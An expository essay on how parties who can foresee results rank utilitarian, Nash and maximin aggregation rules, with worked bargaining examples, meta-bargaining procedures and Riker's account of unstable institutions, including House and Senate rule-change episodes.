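# Outcome-induced preferences over aggregation rules when parties can foresee results

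## The rules in dispute and what it means to foresee their results

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns the preferences of several parties into one decision. Voting rules are examples, as are the bargaining solutions of game theory and the welfare functions economists use to weigh one person's good against another's. Groups sometimes have to choose the rule as well as the decision. In 1918, 66.8% of Swiss voters chose proportional representation over a three-round majority system. In 1993, 53.6% of New Zealand voters chose to give up first-past-the-post, and in 2011, 67.9% of voters in the United Kingdom chose to keep it, according to *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025), a paper in voting theory.

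People choosing a rule can often work out what outcome each option would produce and rank the rules accordingly, so a dispute over outcomes becomes a dispute over procedure. The political scientist William Riker argued that people who expect to lose under a rule will turn against it for that reason. Whether a group gains anything by settling the rule first depends on how uncertain its members still are about who would win.

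### Three towns and three rules

Suppose three towns share a reservoir and must decide how to run it for the coming year. They have three workable plans, and they all trust a study of how each plan would affect each town. They cannot agree on a plan, so someone suggests agreeing on a fair rule and using it to choose one. The table shows how much each town would gain under each plan compared with having no agreement (the figures are invented).

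| Plan | North | Middle | South | Sum | Product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 2 | 19 | 120 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 3 | 18 | 162 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 80 | 4 |

Adding up the gains leads to plan A, multiplying them leads to plan B, and favoring the town that does worst leads to plan C. There is a respectable argument for each method. But the delegates have all read the table and know that North does best under plan A, Middle under plan B and South under plan C, so when they argue about which method is fair, they are also arguing about their towns' water.

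The figures are utilities, numbers that stand for how much a party wants an outcome. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, built such numbers from a person's comparisons between prospects, including uncertain ones such as a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac. These comparisons do not fix the zero or the unit of the scale. If u represents someone's preferences, then au + b represents them equally well for any positive a. So the 12 under North and the 5 under South do not by themselves show that North wants its favorite plan more than South wants its own.

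The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Nash set both bargainers' utilities to zero there, and the table does the same. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, describes a two-person bargaining problem using only the set of utility payoffs from feasible agreements and a point for the status quo. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes at which no party can gain without another losing. Plans A, B and C all lie on it. A fourth plan worth 3, 4 and 2 would lie off it, since plan B gives every town more. By contrast, any move along the frontier makes at least one party worse off, so parties who agree on all the facts can still fail to reach agreement.

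Write u = (u₁, …, uₙ) for the utilities that an outcome gives to n parties, S for the set of feasible outcomes and d for the disagreement point. Three rules for choosing from S recur in most of the debates about fair division:

- The utilitarian rule chooses the outcome with the largest sum of utilities, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.
- The Nash rule looks at the outcomes that leave no party below its disagreement utility, and chooses the one with the largest product of gains, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).
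- The maximin rule chooses the outcome at which the worst-off party does best, so it maximizes min(u₁, …, uₙ).

Nash derived the product, for two bargainers, from three conditions. They should not settle on a point if both would prefer another available one. If the situation is symmetric, they should gain equally. If they would settle on a point, they should still settle on it when some of the other options are removed.

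The scale of utility, which was left open, can change which plan a rule selects. Suppose South reports its gains in units a quarter of the size, so that its column reads 8, 12 and 20. South's wishes are the same, but the sums become 25, 27 and 28, so the utilitarian choice moves from plan A to plan C. The smallest gains become 5, 6 and 4, so the maximin choice moves from plan C to plan B. The Nash rule still selects plan B, because every product has grown by the same factor of four. The utilitarian and maximin rules therefore need a common scale before anyone can apply them, and the parties can foresee who would gain from the choice of scale. South would get 20 of its new units from the utilitarian rule, up from the equivalent of 8.

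### Induced and procedural preferences

A party's induced preference over rules is the ranking it gets by ranking the outcomes that those rules would produce. Party i ranks rule f above rule g exactly when i prefers the outcome of f to the outcome of g, given everyone's known preferences. In symbols:

f ≻ᵢ g if and only if uᵢ(f(S, d)) > uᵢ(g(S, d)).

If two rules lead to the same outcome, party i is indifferent between them. With the original figures, North ranks the utilitarian rule first, then Nash, then maximin. Middle ranks Nash first, then utilitarian, then maximin, and South ranks maximin first, then Nash, then utilitarian.

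Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give the same definition for voting rules, provided the voters have complete information about one another's preferences. Their example has 19 voters and four candidates. Six voters rank the candidates d, b, a, c; five rank them c, a, b, d; four rank them a, c, b, d; and four rank them b, a, c, d. Plurality voting elects d, who has the most first places. A runoff between the two leaders, d and c, elects c by 13 votes to 6. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, elects a. A Condorcet rule, which elects whoever beats every rival head to head, elects b. Because each method elects a different candidate, the six supporters of d rank the methods in the order plurality, Condorcet, Borda, runoff, which matches their ranking of the candidates. The other three groups also rank the methods as they rank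 the winners, so the voters are divided over the methods in the same way as over the candidates.

An induced preference depends on the situation, so it can reverse when the situation changes. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* gives a five-voter example in which plurality elects x and the Borda count elects y. Three of the five voters prefer x, so a majority would keep plurality. With different preferences among the same voters, the two methods still elect x and y respectively, but three voters now prefer y, so a majority would choose Borda. One voter has switched from plurality to Borda without changing any view about voting systems. Results of this kind underlie a theorem in Koray (2000), *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, that among rules that respect unanimity and treat all options alike, only a dictatorship always chooses itself.

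A procedural preference is a liking for a rule for its own sake, whatever it decides. Koray and Slinko credit this approach to the economist Nicolas Houy and illustrate it with a voter who has ethical objections to dictatorship but would personally benefit from one. They accept the point but add that nobody can completely ignore the immediate consequences, which seems right as a description of people. They expect later work to combine the two approaches. The two motives are hard to tell apart because a procedural preference and an induced one often lead to the same choice of rule. When North's delegate praises the utilitarian rule for wasting nothing, the praise may be sincere, but North also gets 12 under that rule. Only a delegate who backs a rule that leaves the home town worse off gives clear evidence of a procedural preference, and the size of the loss gives some idea of how strong that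 preference is.

### Not knowing who one is, and not knowing how a rule will treat one

Philosophers and economists have long hoped that ignorance would make people fair when they choose rules, but they have had two quite different kinds of ignorance in mind.

Behind a veil of ignorance, choosers do not know which party they are. The best-known version comes from the philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry, Rawls imagines people agreeing on principles of justice without knowing their class, race, gender, talents, religion or even their own values, though they do know general facts about economics and psychology. He withholds this knowledge because the rich and powerful would otherwise hold out for terms that favor them. The economist John Harsanyi used a thinner veil, behind which the chooser knows everything about everyone's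 desires and circumstances except which of these people the chooser will turn out to be.

These details affect which plan is chosen in the reservoir table. A Harsanyi chooser, who has an equal chance of being any of the three towns, takes plan A, the utilitarian one, because its average gain is about 6.3, compared with 6 for plan B and about 4.3 for plan C. A chooser who looks only at the worst position takes plan C, where the lowest gain is 4. Rawls argued that people behind his veil would want economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, which is the source of the maximin idea. He applied it to goods such as income, wealth and positions of power rather than to utility, and his thicker veil would hide the table, since it also hides what people want. Harsanyi thought the same parties would choose average utility instead. So leading theorists have disagreed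 about which rule to adopt even when choosers know nothing about their own identity.

Behind a veil of uncertainty, choosers know who they are but cannot predict how a rule will affect them. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) describe someone choosing a decision rule for a long series of collective choices without knowing which side of any later issue he will be on. Self-interest alone leads him to want a rule that works well for a participant who is sometimes in the winning coalition and sometimes in the losing one. In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) attribute the uncertainty to the fact that rules cover many cases and last a long time. Their dairy farmer would strongly oppose a cut in milk price supports, which would almost surely cost him money. He might still support a general rule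 against political interference in any price, because its effect on his wealth is much harder to work out.

The commentary on Buchanan at Econlib, an economics website, stresses that people are actually uncertain about their future positions and need not pretend to be. For example, they know a lot about themselves but not whether they will cause or suffer the next accident, so they have reason to want liability rules that are tolerable from both sides. Distance in time can also create uncertainty. Vermeule (2001) mentions decisions that will mainly affect the decision-maker's descendants, whose attributes may be so hard to predict that the decision-maker does not know whom to favor.

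Foresight, the degree to which each party can predict what each candidate rule would give it, reduces this uncertainty. Buchanan and Tullock argued that a selfish person will back a rule designed to serve a partisan interest only if he (1) can predict what issues will come up, (2) can predict what the generally efficient rule would decide on some of them, (3) finds some of those results worse for him than another rule's, (4) has such a rule available, (5) expects to gain more from it on those issues than he loses on everything else, and (6) can get general agreement to it. They thought the first four conditions might frequently hold. They relied on the last two being hard to meet, because weighing up everything else takes something close to omniscience and a requirement of general agreement blocks rules made for one group's benefit.

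In the reservoir case there is one issue, the study covers it, and no later decisions can offset a loss. Everything on the list holds for North except the last item, since Middle and South will not agree to the utilitarian rule. The same is true of Middle and South and the rules they favor. Requiring general agreement protects each town from a rule that suits only its neighbor, but here it produces only deadlock. Buchanan and Tullock similarly conceded that their analysis had little relevance to societies with permanent, predictable coalitions. This problem is also why Buchanan wanted people to settle rules before they could foresee the cases.

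Vanberg and Buchanan (1989), in *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, separate people's preferences over constitutions into an interest component and a theory component. The theory component is their beliefs about how a rule will work. Two towns with the same interests might disagree because one has misjudged what the Nash rule would do, and a good study would end that disagreement. Foresight removes disagreements of this kind, but it does not reconcile conflicting interests, and it exposes conflicts that mistaken predictions had hidden.

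People who can foresee results can still use the veil of ignorance, but only as a thought experiment, which is all Rawls meant it to be. He said that people can take up the original position at any time by reasoning as if they lacked the information in question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the hypothetical agreement creates no new obligations. Middle's delegate can still ask which rule a person would choose without knowing their town, and may be persuaded by the answer. But a delegate who knows the town and cares only about the home side has no reason to act on that answer, whereas real uncertainty about results would have influenced that delegate too.

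### Calculating the results in advance

Complete foresight is an idealization in most politics, but one proposal in AI safety could bring it much closer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof certificate, or in weaker versions a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. A plan of action with such a certificate is a verified policy, and its guarantee is only as reliable as the world model is accurate. The world model matters most for the choice of rules because it predicts what would happen if the AI did one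 thing or another. Given the parties' utilities over those results, software could fill in a table like the reservoir one for many candidate policies and mark the policy that each rule would choose. An early design by Dalrymple, writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, includes a "bargaining solver" that works out each stakeholder's utility from each policy. Dalrymple and colleagues think cooperation would benefit from specifications that all sides can audit and certificates that they can check with little trust in one another, and they compare this to the inspections that made nuclear treaties possible. If the parties also share the model and the utilities, each of them can look up what the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules would give it before they agree on a rule.

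## Utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules on one frontier: who gains from each

Parties that can foresee what each rule would give them may still agree on one if their rankings of the rules overlap. With two parties, the rankings never overlap if every rule on offer is efficient, meaning it always selects a point on the Pareto frontier. With three parties, the rankings can overlap, but this may not produce a winning rule.

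### Two parties

In an invented case, A and B can reach any outcome with uA + 2uB ≤ 100 and no negative utilities, and each gets 0 if they fail to agree. The frontier is the line uA + 2uB = 100, so A loses two units of utility for every unit B gains.

The utilitarian rule leads to (100, 0), because A loses two units for each one B gains. On the frontier, uA = 100 − 2uB, so the Nash product uA × uB equals 100uB − 2uB². This peaks at uB = 25, which gives (50, 25). The maximin rule raises the lower of the two utilities until they are equal, which happens at about 33.3 each.

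A therefore prefers the utilitarian rule to Nash and Nash to maximin, while B's ranking is the reverse. B has no reason to accept the utilitarian rule, because B would do just as well by walking away.

This reversal happens on any frontier. If A prefers x to y and both points are on the frontier, B must prefer y. Otherwise x would be better for A and at least as good for B, and y would not be on the frontier. A cannot be indifferent between two different points, because B would then prefer one of them and the other would not be on the frontier. So whenever two efficient rules lead to different outcomes, each party prefers a different rule, just as each prefers a different outcome. The argument uses only the parties' rankings of the outcomes, so it covers every efficient rule.

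A compromise between rules does not settle the disagreement between A and B. If they toss a coin between the utilitarian and maximin rules, their expected utilities are (66.7, 16.7), another point on the line. A prefers the toss to the Nash outcome, but B prefers the Nash outcome. If the frontier bulged outward, the toss would fall inside it, and both parties would prefer some points on the frontier to the toss. They could agree to choose one of those points instead but would still disagree about which one.

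Two parties can also agree to drop an inefficient rule. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that the egalitarian rule, which gives everyone the same gain over the disagreement point, is fully efficient only on some problems. If B can never get more than 20, the rule picks (20, 20) even when (100, 20) is available. B loses nothing by switching to (100, 20), and the maximin rule ranks the two points equally unless it includes a tie-break.

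The three rules are also settings of a single dial. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, work with the generalized p-mean, which scores an outcome by

((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

The power mean of uA and uB with exponent p is the ordinary average at p = 1, so maximizing it is the utilitarian rule. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which gives the Nash rule when the disagreement point is zero, and as p falls toward −∞ it becomes the minimum, which gives maximin. On the line uA + 2uB = 100, the best outcome for a given p below 1 has uB/uA = 2^(−1/(1−p)). This puts (uA, uB) at (66.7, 16.7) for p = 0.5 and at (41.4, 29.3) for p = −1. Raising p increases A's utility and reduces B's, so A wants the highest p and B wants the lowest. Proposing a value of p between those of the named rules therefore amounts to proposing a division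 between A and B.

### Changing the scale moves the dispute

The reservoir towns in the previous section could shift the utilitarian and maximin choices by reporting their gains in different units. On the line, a change of units can reverse both parties' rankings of the rules. Multiplying B's utility scale by 3 is one such change, and it leaves B's preferences over outcomes the same. The table gives the results in the original units.

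| Rule | A and B, original scale | A and B, B's scale tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100, 0 | 0, 50 |
| Nash | 50, 25 | 50, 25 |
| Maximin | 33.3, 33.3 | 60, 20 |

B's best point is now worth 150 on B's new scale, more than the 100 A could get, so the utilitarian rule gives everything to B. The maximin rule gives each party 60, which for B equals 20 on the old scale. The Nash product triples at every point, so the Nash rule still picks the same one. The utilitarian rule is now A's least preferred of the three and B's most preferred, the reverse of before.

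If k is the multiplier on B's utility, the utilitarian rule gives everything to A when k is below 2 and everything to B when k is above 2. The maximin rule gives B 100/(k + 2) in the original units, so B's share shrinks as k grows. A negotiator for B should argue for small units, which make B's numbers larger, if they expect the utilitarian rule, and for large units if they expect maximin. At k = 2 the rules no longer conflict, because maximin gives (50, 25) in the original units, the same as Nash, and every point on the line has the same sum. The rules can also be reconciled on a curved frontier. In a proof of Nash's theorem, Kıbrıs rescales the two utilities so that the Nash outcome becomes (1, 1) and the frontier there has a slope of −1. On those scales the Nash outcome has both equal gains and the largest sum. But choosing those scales to get agreement amounts to choosing the Nash rule.

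A defender of the utilitarian or maximin rule can accept all this and reply that some comparisons between people are better than others. Losing a home is worse than losing a parking space, whatever units the owners report. If A and B can agree on such a comparison, it fixes the scale and the rule gives a definite answer. But they would have to agree while knowing that the utilitarian rule gives everything to A if the scaling factor is slightly below 2 and to B if it is slightly above.

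The Nash rule avoids this argument but is open to two others. First, it depends on the disagreement point. If B could get 10 without an agreement, the Nash outcome would move from (50, 25) to (40, 30), so B would gain from having a better fallback or convincing A that it has one. The utilitarian outcome doesn't depend on the disagreement point unless the rule also requires that nobody fall below it. Second, the Nash rule depends on attitudes to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union negotiates with a candidate country over the candidate's tariff t on imports from the Union. If the candidate's utility is t and the Union's is 1 − t, the Nash tariff is 1/2. If the candidate's utility is instead √t, which makes it risk-averse, the Nash tariff falls to 1/3, so the candidate would do better by claiming to be indifferent to risk.

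The parties can also settle the scale by convention, for example by giving each party 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at the best outcome it could get. Maximizing the sum on these scales is the relative utilitarian rule, for which Peitler, an economist at the University of Vienna, gives axioms and a bargaining game that leads to it. Maximizing the smallest number on the same scales gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Kıbrıs defines a party's aspiration as the most it could get from any agreement that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses the furthest feasible point at which every party gets the same fraction of the gain it aspires to. On the line uA + 2uB = 100, the aspirations are 100 and 50, so each party gets half and the outcome is (50, 25). Such a convention prevents the parties from picking their own units, but it also changes which rule they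 are using, and they can calculate that effect too.

### Three parties and three policies

The two-party argument does not apply to three or more parties, because two of them can gain at the expense of a third. Suppose three parties must choose one of three policies, without lotteries, and each gets 0 if they do not agree.

| Policy | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Sum | Product | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
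| P1 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 18 | 96 | 2 |
| P2 | 6 | 7 | 3.5 | 16.5 | 147 | 3.5 |
| P3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 120 | 4 |

The utilitarian rule selects P1, the Nash rule P2 and the maximin rule P3, and each party has a different favorite. In pairwise votes, parties 1 and 3 prefer the utilitarian rule to Nash (party 1 gets 12 rather than 6, and party 3 gets 4 rather than 3.5), parties 1 and 2 prefer Nash to maximin, and parties 2 and 3 prefer maximin to the utilitarian rule. So for every rule, a majority prefers one of the others, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle.

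In a cycle like this, the person who sets the order of the votes effectively chooses the rule. If everyone votes sincerely, the rule left out of the first vote wins. For example, if the first vote is between the utilitarian rule and Nash, the utilitarian rule wins and then loses to maximin. If the parties think ahead, party 1 can see that a first-round win for the utilitarian rule will lead to maximin, party 1's worst result. Party 1 would then join party 2 in voting for Nash, which goes on to beat maximin. A chair who wants the utilitarian rule can still get it from such voters by keeping Nash out of the first vote.

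Lotteries over the policies do not break the cycle. The utilitarian rule would still choose P1 with certainty. The maximin rule would put two-thirds of the probability on P3 and divide the rest between the other policies, giving each party about 5.2. The Nash rule would put about 61% on P2, 28% on P1 and 11% on P3, giving parties 1, 2 and 3 about 7.5, 5.4 and 3.9. The same three majorities appear, but two now depend on small payoff differences. Party 3 prefers the utilitarian rule to Nash by 4 to 3.9, and party 2 prefers Nash to maximin by 5.4 to 5.2.

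Each party's favorite policy has the highest p-mean score over some range of p. P1 scores highest when p is above about 0.61, P2 when p is between about −2.06 and 0.61, and P3 when p is below about −2.06. A committee debating whether p should be 0.5 or 0.7 is in effect choosing between party 2's favorite policy and party 1's. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in p can lead to dramatically different policies.

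The 0-to-1 convention would also end the three rules' disagreement in this case by making them all select P2, which favors party 2. Dividing each party's column by its largest entry gives P2 both the largest sum (about 2.08, against 2.05 for P3 and 1.95 for P1) and the largest minimum (0.5). However, parties 1 and 3 both prefer P1 to P2, so a majority would rather keep the original units and the utilitarian rule.

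### Each rule selects itself

Using each rule to choose among the three rules, and rejecting any that selects a rival, eliminates none of them in the three-policy case. Choosing among the rules there means choosing among P1, P2 and P3, so the test repeats the original comparison. The sums are 18, 16.5 and 15, so the utilitarian rule selects itself. The Nash rule also selects itself because its outcome has the largest product, and maximin does because its outcome has the largest minimum. The test therefore gives no party a reason to give up its favorite.

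Ties aside, these rules would select themselves on any other table too. Each gives every outcome a score that does not depend on which other outcomes are available, and chooses the outcome with the highest score. That outcome also has the highest score in any shorter list that includes it, such as the list of outcomes the competing rules would choose. The same is true of any other rule of this kind. Koray's theorem that only a dictatorship always chooses itself does not contradict this, because it concerns voting rules that use only rankings, whereas these rules use the sizes of the utilities.

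The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can fail the test because the aspirations it uses depend on which outcomes are available. Suppose the feasible outcomes are those with uA + uB ≤ 100 and uB ≤ 50, and the disagreement point is again (0, 0). The aspirations are 100 for A and 50 for B, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule leads to (66.7, 33.3), where each party gets two-thirds of its aspiration. The Nash rule leads to (50, 50). If the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is then used to choose between these two outcomes alone, the aspirations become 66.7 for A and 50 for B. The outcome (66.7, 33.3) gives A all of its aspiration and B two-thirds, while (50, 50) gives A three-quarters and B all. The lower of the two shares is larger under (50, 50), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects the Nash outcome over its own.

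### Bargaining over bargaining rules

Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, modelled disagreement over bargaining rules as a game. Two parties each propose a rule. If the rules lead to different outcomes, the parties discard every outcome that gives either of them more than its own rule gave it. They then apply the same two rules to the remaining outcomes, repeating the process until the rules agree or approach agreement in the limit.

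Suppose that on the frontier with uB ≤ 50, A proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B proposes Nash. A's rule gives A 66.7 and B's rule gives B 50. These payoffs total more than 100, so the parties drop every outcome that gives A more than 66.7. A's aspiration falls from 100 to 66.7, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule then gives A only 57.1. Further cuts reduce A's payoff to 53.3, then 51.6, and so on toward 50. B's proposal does not change, because (50, 50) remains available and has the largest product. The next table shows what A and B end up with for each pair of proposals.

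| | B proposes Nash | B proposes Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A proposes Nash | 50, 50 | 50, 33.3 |
| A proposes Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50, 50 (in the limit) | 66.7, 33.3 |

B does better by proposing Nash whatever A does, and against Nash A cannot get more than 50 with any proposal. So neither can gain by switching when both propose Nash, and the pair is an equilibrium. Kıbrıs calls it the game's only equilibrium. The reviewer of *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* for a mathematics database says more narrowly that only the Nash solution is an equilibrium for every bargaining problem. The example fits the narrower statement, because A loses nothing by proposing Kalai–Smorodinsky against Nash. But when both propose Kalai–Smorodinsky, B can gain by switching.

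Van Damme's theorem covers two parties and limits the rules they may propose. A rule must be efficient, unaffected by a change in either party's utility scale, and equal in its treatment of parties whose situations are symmetric. It must also be risk sensitive, meaning that a party does no worse when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. The result depends heavily on these limits. By Nash's theorem, only the Nash rule has the first three properties and also keeps the same choice when the parties remove options they had not chosen. Every other permitted rule therefore changes its choice after some such removals.

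The requirement about scales also rules out the utilitarian and maximin rules, so van Damme's theorem does not settle the original three-way dispute. If the parties could propose them anyway, the procedure would get stuck. On the line uA + 2uB = 100, suppose A proposes Nash and B proposes maximin. A asks for 50 and B for 33.3, which together exceed what the frontier allows. The parties then remove every outcome that gives either of them more than they asked for, but (50, 25) and (33.3, 33.3) both remain. Each rule chooses the same point as before, so the parties would repeat the same demands forever.

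One can also doubt that the cuts are fair. Thomson (2022) reports in the survey *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that Luce and Raiffa criticized Nash's condition on removed options in 1957 because some removals favor one party and seem to call for adjusting the choice. Nash also expressed misgivings about the condition, according to the survey. In the example, every cut removes outcomes that were good for A and none that were good for B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule then gives A less, while the Nash rule's choice stays the same. Someone who thinks A's lost opportunities should have counted will see the result as a product of the procedure.

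Van Damme's procedure can also waste utility. If A proposes Nash and B proposes Kalai–Smorodinsky, each asks for less than the other would have granted, and they end at (50, 33.3), short of the frontier. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, noted the procedure's inefficiency and proposed a modified version that reaches the same conclusions. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, used a different game, which also supports Nash, to remove the limits on what parties may propose and extend the result to any number of players.

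Other procedures select other rules. In 1988, Chun modified van Damme's procedure so that it selects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead of Nash. Chun's version was not efficient either, and Naeve-Steinweg (2002), in *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, revised it to add some desirable properties while keeping the result. In another variant of Chun's procedure, from *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every game. Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *The Averaging Mechanism*, designed a procedure in which each party's best move, whatever the other does, is to propose the rule that makes that party the dictator. The outcome is the discrete Raiffa solution, which is found by averaging the two parties' best cases, treating that average as a new disagreement point, and repeating until reaching the frontier.

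On the frontier with uB ≤ 50, the procedures lead to these results:

| Procedure | Rule it supports | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Damme | Nash | 50 | 50 |
| Chun, as revised by Naeve-Steinweg | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Variant of Chun's procedure | Egalitarian | 50 | 50 |
| Averaging mechanism | Discrete Raiffa | 62.5 | 37.5 |

The egalitarian result matches the Nash result only on these scales. If B's scale doubled, the egalitarian result would match the Kalai–Smorodinsky result instead. All four results are on the frontier, so the two-party argument applies to the procedures just as it applied to the rules. A should hold out for Chun's procedure, and B should hold out for van Damme's.

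Small details of a procedure can change the winner. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes a two-player game in which the players can revise their claims or insist on them in a final ultimatum. The game leads to the Nash solution if they may make no revisions and to Kalai–Smorodinsky if they may make all of them. In the example, A would gain 16.7 from unlimited revisions. In *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992), the disagreement point rises step by step until it reaches the frontier, and the feasible set is not cut. In *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012), the parties make concessions, and two parties with what the paper calls dual egalitarian criteria end up at the Nash solution.

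The parties could let an arbitrator choose the rule. According to Vartiainen (2007), Border and Segal (1997) worked out an arbitrator's preferences over bargaining solutions under certain axioms, holding the disagreement point fixed, and their analysis supports the Nash solution. A would still need a reason to accept an arbitrator with those preferences, because Kalai–Smorodinsky would give A 16.7 more.

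There is a stronger reason to expect the Nash outcome, and it does not depend on anyone thinking the Nash rule is fair. In Rubinstein's (1982) bargaining model, two players take turns making offers until one accepts. Kıbrıs reports a result by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) that the players' payoffs approach the Nash solution as they become more patient. Suppose A and B, on the line uA + 2uB = 100, expect this kind of bargaining if they fail to agree on a rule. Their fallback is then close to (50, 25) instead of (0, 0). B would refuse the utilitarian rule, which gives B nothing, and A would refuse maximin, which gives A 33.3. Any other efficient outcome would also leave one of them with less than the fallback, so both could accept only a rule that gives them roughly the fallback.

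## Voting on voting rules when everyone knows the results

Groups that are too large to bargain usually vote on which rule to use. If all the members can foresee the results of each rule, the problems of majority voting over outcomes also arise when the group votes on rules. Riker's argument against the stability of institutions rests on this point.

### Riker's argument

Suppose three people divide 100 coins by majority vote. Any division will lose to some other one, because whenever one person has coins, the other two can vote to take them and share them. For example, (50, 50, 0) loses to (60, 0, 40), which loses to (0, 45, 55), which loses to (50, 50, 0) again. So there is no equilibrium, meaning a division that no majority wants to replace.

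Voting cycles also arise beyond the coin example. *Metapreferences and the Reasons for Stability in Social Choice* (Grofman and Uhlaner, 1985) summarizes theorems by Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield showing that when voters care about several issues at once, nearly every possible outcome belongs to a voting cycle, outside very special cases. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) describes majority rule as almost always in disequilibrium unless something artificially restrains preferences.

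Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, concluded that people's tastes rarely lead to a stable outcome, so political scientists should study institutions, the procedures that determine which of the many possible majorities prevails. But people also choose institutions, and they care about the outcomes. Riker therefore called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". A rule that favors some people's tastes lasts only while those who lose under it cannot replace it.

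Suppose the group appoints a chair, who makes one offer for dividing the coins. The offer stands if a majority accepts it, and otherwise nobody gets anything. The chair keeps 99 coins and gives one to the next person around the table, who accepts because one coin is better than none.

| Rule | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 is chair | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 is chair | 0 | 99 | 1 |
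| Person 3 is chair | 1 | 0 | 99 |

Each rule gives a definite result, but persons 2 and 3 would both gain by making person 2 the chair instead of person 1. Persons 3 and 1 would then gain by switching to person 3, and persons 1 and 2 by switching back to person 1. The choice of rule therefore cycles, as the choice of division did before the rules were introduced.

Losers can also raise a new issue instead of trying to change the rules. Grofman and Uhlaner report Riker's example of the American Whigs, who kept losing on the conflict between agrarian and commercial interests and brought slavery into national politics in the mid-nineteenth century. Nurmi (1983), in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession*, identifies disequilibrium, strategic voting and agenda manipulation as the causes of political change in Riker's theory.

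### Why rules last anyway

Many legislative rules last for generations, though Riker's argument alone would imply that legislatures replace them often. Grofman and Uhlaner also note that observers almost never find majorities cycling. One explanation, which they associate with the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast among others, is that procedure stops the cycles. A legislature may require every motion to defeat the status quo, forbid amendments that stray from the subject, and send each issue to its own committee. Shepsle called the result a structure-induced equilibrium, an outcome that is stable only because the procedure prevents some of the votes that would upset it.

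Riker's objection applies directly to this explanation. People will have induced preferences over procedures, and if a procedure could lead to several outcomes, they will judge it by its expected utility. Defenders of the explanation accept this but point to three differences between choosing a rule and choosing an outcome:

- Groups seldom change their rules by simple majority. If the three people with the coins could replace the chair only by unanimous vote, the first chair would keep the job, since any change would cost that person at least 98 coins.
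- Attacking a rule is risky. The people in control can punish a failed attempt, whereas the theorems on cycling assume that anyone can propose anything at no cost.
- Any reform has to beat the existing rule. If person 1 is chair, a majority would accept person 2 as a replacement but not person 3, so the range of possible changes is narrower than the cycle suggests.

Under this answer, people still have induced preferences over rules, and these would cycle if changing a rule were free and needed only a simple majority. The obstacles to change also come from rules or from the power that rules confer. Person 1 has good reason to praise the unanimity requirement, and persons 2 and 3 have as much reason to oppose it as to oppose the chair. A two-thirds requirement would not help in a group of three, because two people are enough to meet it. The answer explains why an existing rule is hard to remove,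 but not how people who can foresee the results would agree on a rule in the first place.

Shepsle later became more doubtful about the obstacles too. In *The Rules of the Game*, Shepsle (2016) argues that a group that governs itself cannot commit itself to its own rules, since a majority can change, suspend or break them. In January 1890, for example, Democrats in the US House of Representatives were blocking business by refusing to answer the roll call, which left the House without a quorum. On one vote there were 161 in favor, 2 against and 165 Democrats present but silent. Speaker Thomas Reed had the silent members counted as present, although the standing rules did not provide for this, and a majority upheld him. About two weeks later the House wrote the practice into its rules.

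The Senate had a stronger barrier. Its rules required a two-thirds vote to end debate on a rule change, and another rule carried this requirement over from each Congress to the next. In 1975 two senators who wanted to make it easier to end debate moved to take up their proposal and close debate on that motion at once. The majority leader objected that the rules prohibited this. A simple majority set the objection aside, supporting the vice president's reading of the procedure over the text of the rules. The Senate then compromised by lowering the threshold for ordinary business to three-fifths of the whole membership and keeping two-thirds for rule changes.

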